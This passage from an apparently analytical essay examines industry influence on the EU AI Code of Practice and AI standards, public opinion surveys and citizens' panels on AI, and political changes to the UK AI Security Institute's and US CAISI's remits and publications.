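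The Commission rejected the wider charge of unequal access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement that the companies would have special workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Defending the workshops as necessary would have been more convincing.

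### Whether the drafts followed company requests

In the third draft, which came out in March 2025, the drafters weakened several passages that companies had objected to. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the drafts with confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

| Subject | What the companies wanted | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Make assessing it optional | Developers must assess it | Optional, for "potential consideration" |
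| Data from third parties | No duty to prove compliance with copyright law | Check the data for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Copyright infringement by a model | Lighter copyright duties | Prohibit infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

The change on discrimination is the strongest evidence of company influence. Google and Microsoft made the same specific request in identical words, and the next draft included the change they wanted. The copyright changes also moved toward the companies' position, but the drafters might have chosen "reasonable efforts" as a compromise between angry publishers and angry developers.

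The sequence of events alone doesn't prove that the requests caused the changes. The papers went to national governments, and there is no published record of whether or how their contents reached the drafters. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits feedback from the survey, the companies' workshops and the working groups with "substantial changes", but doesn't specify whose feedback led to them. There was also political pressure for lighter regulation. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, had warned that European regulation could kill AI, and the commissioner responsible for the Code, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that it would create no "extra burden". The drafters could have softened the text to suit the Commission without giving the companies' papers much weight.

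They may also have accepted the companies' legal argument that the second draft demanded more than the AI Act did. Members of the European Parliament who had followed the Act argued nearly the opposite. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports a letter in which they expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were reinterpreting and narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. Their letter has more authority as an account of the public interest than a campaign group's opinion, although a few signatories can't speak for the whole Parliament.

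Corporate Europe Observatory also chose its examples because the companies had got their way, which weakens its evidence. A fair test would list every request from companies and from civil society, and count how many the authors granted to each. If each side made 50 requests and got 10, reporting only three of the companies' successes would make an even-handed process look captured. The Commission could make such a count possible by publishing all the feedback forms with the names of the organisations.

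The companies did not get everything they wanted, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that Meta refused to sign the final Code. But the change on discrimination largely survived. The final Code, published by the Commission in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on that list, although developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

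Those four risks are also close to the priorities of many AI safety researchers. A network of experts who cared more about catastrophes than about discrimination could have produced the same list without Google's influence. Since prominent safety researchers were among the authors, this explanation deserves about as much attention as lobbying.

Even without secret access, the companies had leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers refuse to sign it. The drafters therefore had to consider whether Google or Microsoft would accept each draft. A civil society participant told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". No charity could make a comparable threat by refusing to take part. Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out, but others feared that leaving would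 only weaken the text.

The evidence suggests that the companies had more access and probably influenced some passages. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown how much of the change the companies caused. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the Code as "shaped to a significant extent by industry participation".

The companies still have access after the Code is drafted. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. A digital rights group can't join on the same terms because it has no model and so can't sign the Code. Discussions about how to interpret a rule can matter as much as its wording, and fewer outsiders will follow them.

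### Meetings outside the consultation

Some of the most useful conversations take place in private meetings, such as the one during the drafting where Google complained about being outnumbered. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission gave "privileged access" to a few leading American companies near the end of the process. If they are right, those companies had the attention of the drafters or officials when most other participants could no longer comment.

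Published meeting logs can help check such claims. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) used internal documents and data analysis to argue that technology companies had disproportionate access to senior European policymakers during the final negotiations on the AI Act. Those negotiations took place before the AI Office existed, so the report is evidence about how the Act was written but not about how the office behaves.

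Even complete meeting logs need careful reading. An entry for "artificial intelligence" might refer to a lobbyist's attempt to weaken a rule, an official's complaint about an unsafe product, or a discussion of where to build a data centre. A company with ten product lines also has more reasons to meet ministers than a consumer group does. The share of meetings held with companies is therefore only a rough measure of access.

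The problem is worse for AI safety institutes. British departments publish ministers' and the most senior officials' meetings with outside organisations, but these records would not include a tester's weekly call with OpenAI. Such a call would hardly be suspicious anyway, because the tester can't do the job without speaking to the company. A more useful log would leave out routine testing and cover meetings where the institute's leaders discuss test priorities, publication and advice to ministers. It would also record meetings with consumer groups, unions and charities, so readers could see whether anyone outside industry got to discuss the same decisions.

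### Who writes the European standards

The AI Act leaves many details to technical standards. These standards cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, rather than the general-purpose models that the Code covers. Experts on a joint committee of two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. The Commission only sends observers, most of them from the AI Office.

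Neither organisation publishes a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public pages to link 143 people to the committee.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group counts the consultants with the companies, which gives 55%. More than half of the company delegates worked for European firms, although the largest American firms had several each, including four from Microsoft and four from IBM.

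The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have from 39% to 68% of the places, depending on how many of the missing experts worked for them. The group sees no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but that seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise the role on LinkedIn.

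A survey of the committee's members in March 2025 seems to contradict the group's figure. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that the results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not say how many people answered or give figures for each category. A year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had a majority.

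The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the survey counted many of them as independents, the online search would give a similar result, because only 38% of its 143 people worked directly for companies. Labeling consultants as either independent or industry could be wrong. A consultant might be a retired engineer with no clients or might speak for a company that prefers not to appear, and consultants don't have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

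Votes also matter more than head counts. Delegations from national standards bodies vote on the drafts, while the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment do not. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch national committees that prepare those votes. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making similar points, who all turned out to have the same line manager.

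People working for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee agreed on, so they can't simply vote for Microsoft's. But they can influence how the committee reaches its position, and they have more time for the work than most volunteers.

Companies have nevertheless lost at least one important argument. Large American technology firms wanted the committee to adopt an international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard deals with risks to the organisation that uses AI, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that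 companies welcomed the delay, but nobody has documented this.

This case suggests that a public body with its own experts can check an industry's influence over the text even when it can't control who takes part in drafting it. The European Commission also points to other checks on that influence. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the one on making the committee more inclusive. The EU gives the four representative organisations between about €366,000 and €1.65 million each a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. A large technology company could easily spend more on AI standards alone.

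Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it needed. That is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could disclose their employer and stay on the committee. The Commission argued against disclosure on the grounds that the standards organisations are private and that it would have to assess the effect on their business model.

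The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) what legal means the Commission had to make the standards organisations publish more. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open, and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

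## What surveys and citizens' panels say the public wants

Consultation replies can differ widely from public opinion. If a fifth of the population strongly opposes a policy, and those people are ten times as likely as everyone else to comment, they will write about 71% of the comments, however many come in.

In a probability sample, researchers pick addresses at random, so nearly everybody has a chance of selection, and then weight the answers to correct for groups who responded less. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give a certain answer, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 2,140 people who split evenly, that is 2.1 percentage points. Weighting makes the results less precise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for an American survey of that size, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140 people.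 The margin does not include errors caused by leading questions.

Members of a citizens' panel are chosen by lot or quota, and they hear evidence and debate with one another before they recommend anything. A panel is far too small to measure public opinion, but it can show what people conclude once they have had time to learn about a subject. Many survey respondents may be considering the subject for the first time.

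### British surveys

The most careful British evidence is the survey *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute. They invited 5,650 people from a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 took part in October and November 2024. Interviewers telephoned 222 of them, including people who don't use the internet and would be unlikely to answer an online consultation.

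In the survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen, the research centre that runs the panel, reports that people across the political spectrum shared this view. The figure is slightly weaker evidence of support for a new AI law than it looks, because someone could give that answer and still think existing laws are enough. When asked more directly, 88% said it was important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that risks serious harm, a power the UK institute does not have.

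Half of the respondents said that their views and values were not represented in decisions about AI and how it affects their lives, while 27% said they were. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring whether the public feels represented, but the question also covers decisions by companies and employers, so the answers can't show how much of the discontent is about AI safety institutes.

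Most people seem to have no view of the UK institute, so it has a weak claim to symbolic representation. In December 2025, YouGov surveyed a weighted sample of 2,774 adults for *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights that advises campaigners on their messages. *UK Compass* found that 54% had no opinion of the institute, more than for any other institution in the survey. The institute's net score (favourable minus unfavourable) was −8, compared with +26 for independent regulators. If the other 46% all gave an opinion, about 19% viewed the institute favourably and 27% unfavourably.

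People still want a body like the AI Security Institute to have legal powers. In the same survey, 78% preferred giving government the power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. *UK AI Compass*, a companion page, describes this as support for powers for "the AI Security Institute, or similar". ControlAI, which campaigns against the rapid development of superintelligence, reports in its *2025 Poll Results* that 74% supported turning the institute into a regulator. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 28% of the public would support giving new powers to a body they had no opinion of. They probably support a public watchdog in general and might be just as happy with a different one.

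Suspicion of industry influence is widespread. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 84% of 1,928 UK adults polled for the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker works, were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. One civil servant in a focus group for *UK Compass* said that many of the advisers on AI policy came from the leading AI companies. These answers matter for public trust, but they are poor evidence of industry capture, since most respondents have no way of knowing who influenced a decision.

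### American and European surveys

Americans also want more regulation, according to several surveys from autumn 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day. On data centres, 71% did not trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government.

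Independent testing is popular even when people are asked to accept delays. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Parker reports almost the same result in Britain, where 89% agreed that AI products should wait until they were proven safe, even if that slowed things down.

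The surveys also show some public support for the worries that led governments to set up the institutes. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, about eight in ten American adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation.

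The most comparable EU-wide survey is older and deals with AI at work. The European Commission's pollsters interviewed more than 26,000 people for it in spring 2024. More than 60% had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, but 84% thought the technology needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Respondents wanted both AI and safeguards, which the AI Act is supposed to deliver together, so the survey gives little guidance on what the AI Office should do when the two conflict.

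### How the wording changes the answers

Americans' apparent support for a federal AI agency depends on the question. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the same season, only 33% chose a new federal agency in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which let respondents pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Someone who liked the idea of an agency might still have preferred other options.

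In Navigator's list, 48% chose independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry, the most popular option, while only 21% chose AI companies. An AI safety institute fits neither description very well, because it is part of the government and hires some of its staff from the industry.

A survey question can also exaggerate agreement if it offers only two extreme answers. In *UK Compass*, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Someone who thought existing laws were about right would have had to choose the answer they disliked less or decline to answer.

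The sponsors of these polls often want a particular result. Parker argues for stricter rules and ControlAI campaigns for them, but an organisation with different aims found something similar. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* recommends ways to speed up the adoption of AI. Its 2025 survey of 3,727 UK adults found that 39% saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, and that most thought government rather than companies should be mainly responsible for making it safe. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but one pollster's wording can't easily explain the general agreement between the polls.

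Support for regulation doesn't show how much people care about it compared with other issues. When Navigator asked Americans to name five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 21% included AI, up from 7% ten months earlier, while 61% included the cost of living.

### Where the public and AI experts disagree

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but they worry almost as much about weak regulation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

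| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
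| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

If an institute's staff thought like these experts, they would probably share the public's concern about false information and bias but give less attention to jobs and loneliness. This gap could arise even if no company tried to influence the staff.

The survey gives little information about testers in particular, because too few government employees took part for McClain and colleagues to report their answers separately. The researchers also couldn't weight the expert sample, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Different experts might have answered if the researchers had chosen other conferences.

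Experts' trust in companies seems to depend on where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People who distrust companies may avoid working for them, or working for one may change their minds. Either way, an institute that recruited only from companies would probably have staff who trust companies more than one that also recruited from universities. Experts differed even more by gender, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to be good for the country.

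### Public worries and the institutes' research

One test of substantive representation is whether an institute studies the harms people fear. The UK institute's May 2025 research agenda lists cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly biology and chemistry), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It also includes work on safeguards, controlling AI systems and making them behave as people intend.

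The table compares this agenda with British survey results, or with American ones where they address an item more directly. The percentages come from different questions, so they don't form a ranking.

| Harm | Survey result | On the UK institute's agenda? | Other British bodies with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 77% of UK adults extremely or very concerned | Partly, as criminal misuse | Ofcom, police |
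| Threats to children's safety | 51% of men and 65% of women in the UK concerned | Partly, as criminal misuse | Ofcom, police |
| Loss of privacy | 58% of men and 69% of women in the UK concerned | Not a separate theme | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Fewer jobs | 74% of UK adults expect this | Not a separate theme | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Weaker problem-solving skills | 66% of UK adults chose this as a concern about chatbots | Not a separate theme | Department for Education |
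| Biased content | 50% of UK adults chose this as a concern about chatbots | Not a separate theme | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Inaccurate information | 74% of people in the UK aged 16 and over concerned | Partly, as human influence | Ofcom |
| Less connection between people | 57% of US adults highly concerned | Partly, through work on emotional reliance | No obvious lead |
| Threat to human survival | 73% of US adults very or somewhat concerned | Yes | No obvious lead |

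The figure on inaccurate information comes from an annual DSIT survey that ran from November 2025 to March 2026. The figures on problem-solving and bias come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the other British figures come from *UK Compass*.

Public and specialist concerns match best on catastrophes. At least a third of UK adults were extremely concerned about AI and nuclear risks. In a US survey by Navigator, 44% put "safety and security" among their top two concerns. But that option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result does not show support for any particular programme.

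The clearest gap is over ordinary use of chatbots, the kind of system the UK institute spends much of its time testing. People most often selected the concern that chatbot users would lose the ability to solve problems and think critically. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 Americans that June and asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common theme was the weakening of human skills and relationships, so the chatbot finding doesn't seem to be an accident of the options respondents were given.

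The UK institute's agenda matches the British public's worries better than the US centre's agenda matches those of Americans. None of the US centre's main tasks covers jobs or people's relationships. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks, which also leave out jobs and privacy. However, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces or proposes laws on both.

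A gap between the public's concerns and an institute's work may simply reflect how a government divides responsibilities. The Information Commissioner's Office already handles privacy, and the public would not be better represented if an AI institute's red team duplicated its investigations. In February 2025, ministers also removed bias from the UK institute's remit. Whether the public loses anything depends on whether another body does the work. Other bodies are clearly responsible for jobs and privacy. It is less clear who should test whether a chatbot weakens its users' reasoning before a company releases it to millions of people, and no education department is known to have early access to new models.

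How much people worry about a risk also doesn't reliably show how much they want the government to spend on it. Someone might worry about deepfakes every week and hardly ever about engineered diseases, yet want the government to spend more on preventing the diseases because they could kill far more people. Pollsters could measure these priorities better by describing what the institute can do and asking people how they would divide its £66 million, but none appears to have done so.

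A good match between people's worries and an institute's work wouldn't prove that the institute had listened to them. Specialists were worrying about AI and biological weapons well before pollsters asked the public about them. To meet Pitkin's standard, an institute would also have to respond to what people wanted or explain why it hadn't. The UK institute could do the latter fairly easily by publishing a list of the common worries it doesn't study, with the name of the body that studies each one.

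### Citizens' panels on AI

The best-known British panel on AI, the People's Panel on AI, took place around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, brought together 11 members of the public chosen for their mix of backgrounds. For several days they followed public events held alongside the summit, questioned speakers and discussed what they had heard.

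The panel's members asked for a global body to govern AI, a British system of governance centred on citizens, and help for workers whose jobs would change. Most of these recommendations were broad enough that a minister could agree with them without doing anything different. The government had not commissioned the panel and does not appear to have published a formal reply.

Belgium held a larger panel in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Its foreign ministry recruited 60 residents through a lottery adjusted to make the group resemble the population. They met over three weekends. They saw benefits in AI but wanted safeguards and better public education about it. The government intended the results to inform the EU's priorities for the following five years. The EU institutions do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply.

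The Belgian panel could hardly have influenced the AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on its substance in December 2023, before the panel first met. The panel might have been more useful a few months later, when the AI Office was deciding how to run the drafting of the Code of Practice and many details were still open.

Companies have paid for deliberation too. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave, though Meta decided what to do with the answers. With that many participants, researchers could measure how opinions changed, which they can't do reliably with 11 or even 60 people.

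No AI safety institute appears to have commissioned a citizens' panel. The UK institute's founding paper raised the idea of public input, but there is no public record of a panel helping to set the institute's priorities. The institute has surveyed the public on whether AI systems should behave like people and to find out how many people use them for emotional support. These surveys help researchers understand users, but they don't cover what the public thinks the institute should work on.

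The government has consulted people in more depth before. Ahead of the government's 2023 white paper on AI, its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired the research firm BritainThinks to hold focus groups and run a poll on transparency, fairness and accountability. The focus group members gave their views but, unlike members of a citizens' panel, had no power to write recommendations together.

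### Whether lay people can judge

The case for citizens' panels is strongest on questions of value, such as whether an AI system that makes decisions about people should put accuracy ahead of explaining those decisions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. An engineer could measure how much accuracy a system would lose by giving explanations, but the engineer's training can't settle whether the explanations are worth that loss.

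People know little about AI. In late 2024, only 18% of UK adults had heard of AI being used to assess claims for welfare benefits, and 61% had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Learning more may change what people think. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about certain risks. This is a reason not to treat poll results as instructions, but a weaker objection to citizens' panels, which are meant to give people the information they lack.

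If an institute ran its own citizens' panel, its staff would probably invite speakers they knew and respected, and the panel might then repeat the views of the same circle of experts. Letting critics of the institute choose half of the speakers would reduce this problem, as would letting panel members request their own witnesses. The organisers also choose the question, and sixty people asked how to make AI safe will probably give different advice from sixty people asked whether the government should spend the money on hospitals instead.

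Small panels can also miss the people whom a technology affects most. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about the police using facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. A panel of 11 that matched the British population might have no Black members. The survey's organisers recruited extra Black and Asian respondents for this reason. Panel organisers can do the same if they accept that the panel will no longer match the population.

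The most difficult objection to citizens' panels is that their members are unelected and can't be voted out if their advice turns out badly. A minister who followed a panel against the wishes of Parliament would be hard to defend, but so would a minister who did the same with the institute's own advisers. A panel that only advises, as NICE's Citizens Council did for years, takes no power from ministers or Parliament.

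Members of the public may not be very interested in overseeing AI themselves. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator. An oversight committee with citizen involvement got 30% in England and 48% in Northern Ireland, although the Northern Irish sample was small. The institute's earlier review, *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), however, found a desire for diverse groups to take part in decisions. Many people apparently want experts to check AI's safety, provided that the experts are independent and that someone asks the public first about questions of values.

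A panel would be most useful if it met before an institute divides its annual budget and considered a question narrow enough that the answer could change a programme. For example, its members might hear from the testers, an economist and a teacher, and then decide whether the institute should spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's learning than on another round of cyberattack tests.

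## Who changed the institutes' remits and what they publish

Politicians and their appointees, not citizens' panels, have made the biggest changes to what AI safety institutes study and publish. No public record appears to show that they consulted anyone outside government first. The table lists four of these changes.

| Decision | Who made it | Reason given | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
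| UK institute's new name and narrower remit, February 2025 | Peter Kyle, then technology secretary | Security risks and "public expectations" | Security agencies; developers who might have faced tests for bias |
| US centre's new name and role, June 2025 | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, at President Trump's direction | Innovation, and an end to "censorship and regulations" | American developers |
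| Pause in publishing US model evaluations, June 2026 | Sean Cairncross, national cyber director, and other officials, according to press reports | Fear of misuse while a new executive order took effect | Officials in charge of new classified tests; developers with embarrassing results |
| Closer White House control of the US centre, 2026 | Lutnick and White House officials, according to press reports | Better coordination | White House officials |

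Companies appear several times in the last column, but gaining from a decision shows only that they had a motive. To call it capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would also need to define the public interest clearly, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry worked effectively to cause that shift.

### Britain's "public expectations"

Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

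Kyle wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey, consultation or panel. The surveys give this claim some support, since large majorities of British adults worry about deepfakes and at least a third are extremely concerned about AI and nuclear risks. But when the Ada Lovelace Institute asked adults about chatbots, half chose biased content as a concern. Ten months after the renaming, 54% still had no opinion of the institute, so few people can have had firm expectations of it. Kyle may have meant that people expect any state safety body to deal with terrorists and hackers first. That is a plausible guess about the public, but a poll could have tested it cheaply.

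The letter did name two other programmes in Kyle's department that would deal with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports new ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The letter partly meets Pitkin's requirement that representatives explain themselves. But neither programme obviously replaces testing OpenAI's or Google's next model for bias before millions of people use it, which an institute with early access could have done.

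The security argument was stronger. Kyle pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models wherever they came from. He also kept in its remit the risk that AI systems might become dangerous without human direction, citing the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The government had commissioned that report, so he was partly relying on an expert network that his own department paid for.

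Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, welcomed the prospect of the renamed institute examining AI in defence. But she warned against superficial checks that would clear such systems before they were ready. She also argued that safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships, a timely concern because the government had announced a memorandum with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

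The renaming doesn't meet the test for capture. The policy shift is certain, because Kyle put it in writing. But it's debatable whether the shift went against the public interest, since work on the risk of biological weapons might prevent far more harm than the same money spent on bias. Nobody has produced evidence that a company asked for the change, either. Developers may have been glad to avoid tests for bias, but their lobbyists probably wouldn't have requested a new team to study how criminals use their products.

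Two other explanations fit at least as well. Defence and intelligence bodies already worked with the institute and had reasons to want more of its time. The mention of freedom of speech suggests Kyle wanted to reassure people, perhaps in Washington, who suspected that AI safety meant policing what chatbots could say.

### From safety institute to industry's contact point

Lutnick expressed that suspicion when he remade the American institute four months later. CIO Dive quotes him as complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since companies took part in its tests voluntarily. Lutnick's statement showed developers the administration's attitude but did not free them from any legal duty.

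Some supporters of AI safeguards were relieved that the institute had survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the new centre a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. The centre's later work mostly supports that description. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre was expected to move from AI safety to speeding up AI, but kept testing models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

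The change in whom the tests were supposed to protect was clearer. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the centre to work with developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". Securing OpenAI's systems against hackers also helps OpenAI's customers. But a centre with this task has less reason to examine harms from products that work as their developers intended, such as a chatbot making people worse at thinking for themselves.

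American developers gained a friendly contact in government and skilled testers without obviously giving anything up. That doesn't show that industry captured the centre either. There is no public evidence that a company designed its new role, and Trump and Lutnick had their own political reasons for disliking regulation. Chris Fall, the centre's director in May 2026, still claimed to serve more than industry, saying that new testing agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest", Axios reports.

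### The order to stop publishing

A month after Fall's statement, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Trump had signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI on 2 June 2026. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop a classified process under the order for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would then decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd did not list the public among the recipients.

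On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says officials increasingly feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A public report on a model's hacking skills might help attackers choose their tools, but the centre could have avoided most of that danger by publishing its main findings without its methods.

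The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but several publications had come out since June:

- NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre completed this assessment on 8 July and judged the model probably the most capable of its kind when it came out.
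- In July, the AI Security Institute published a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which was weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.
- NIST also lists later work on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft guidance on uplift.

NIST's news page lists evaluations of several Chinese models since the centre was renamed in 2025, but apparently none of American models. The last joint British and American test of an unreleased model on the page dates from before the renaming. Americans can therefore read their government's findings on the weaknesses of Chinese systems, but not on those of the chatbots most of them use. This suits American developers and an administration that wants American AI to dominate.

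OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the idea that industry silenced the centre. Gizmodo reports that the company called for a stronger centre the week before the order became public, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. These appeals make it harder to argue that the largest developers wanted the centre to disappear. They don't prove that OpenAI favoured publication, because it might have wanted skilled testers who kept their findings private.

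The known objections came from politicians. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and developers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. An Associated Press story on ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. That comparison makes a better case for publication than Budd's argument because it starts with the people who use the product.

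Rivalry inside the government may explain the order to stop publishing better than lobbying does. The Wall Street Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. If they were right, the order to stop publishing came partly from one set of officials taking over another's work. No action by a company has been documented, so the order fails the third part of the capture test.

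### Politicians above the centre, companies around the politicians

By November, centre staff were also reporting informally to the White House. According to Reuters, Lutnick had invited two officials, Cairncross and Kratsios, to co-manage the centre, so one of the people who reportedly ordered it to stop publishing now helps to run it. A White House official told The Information that the change was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

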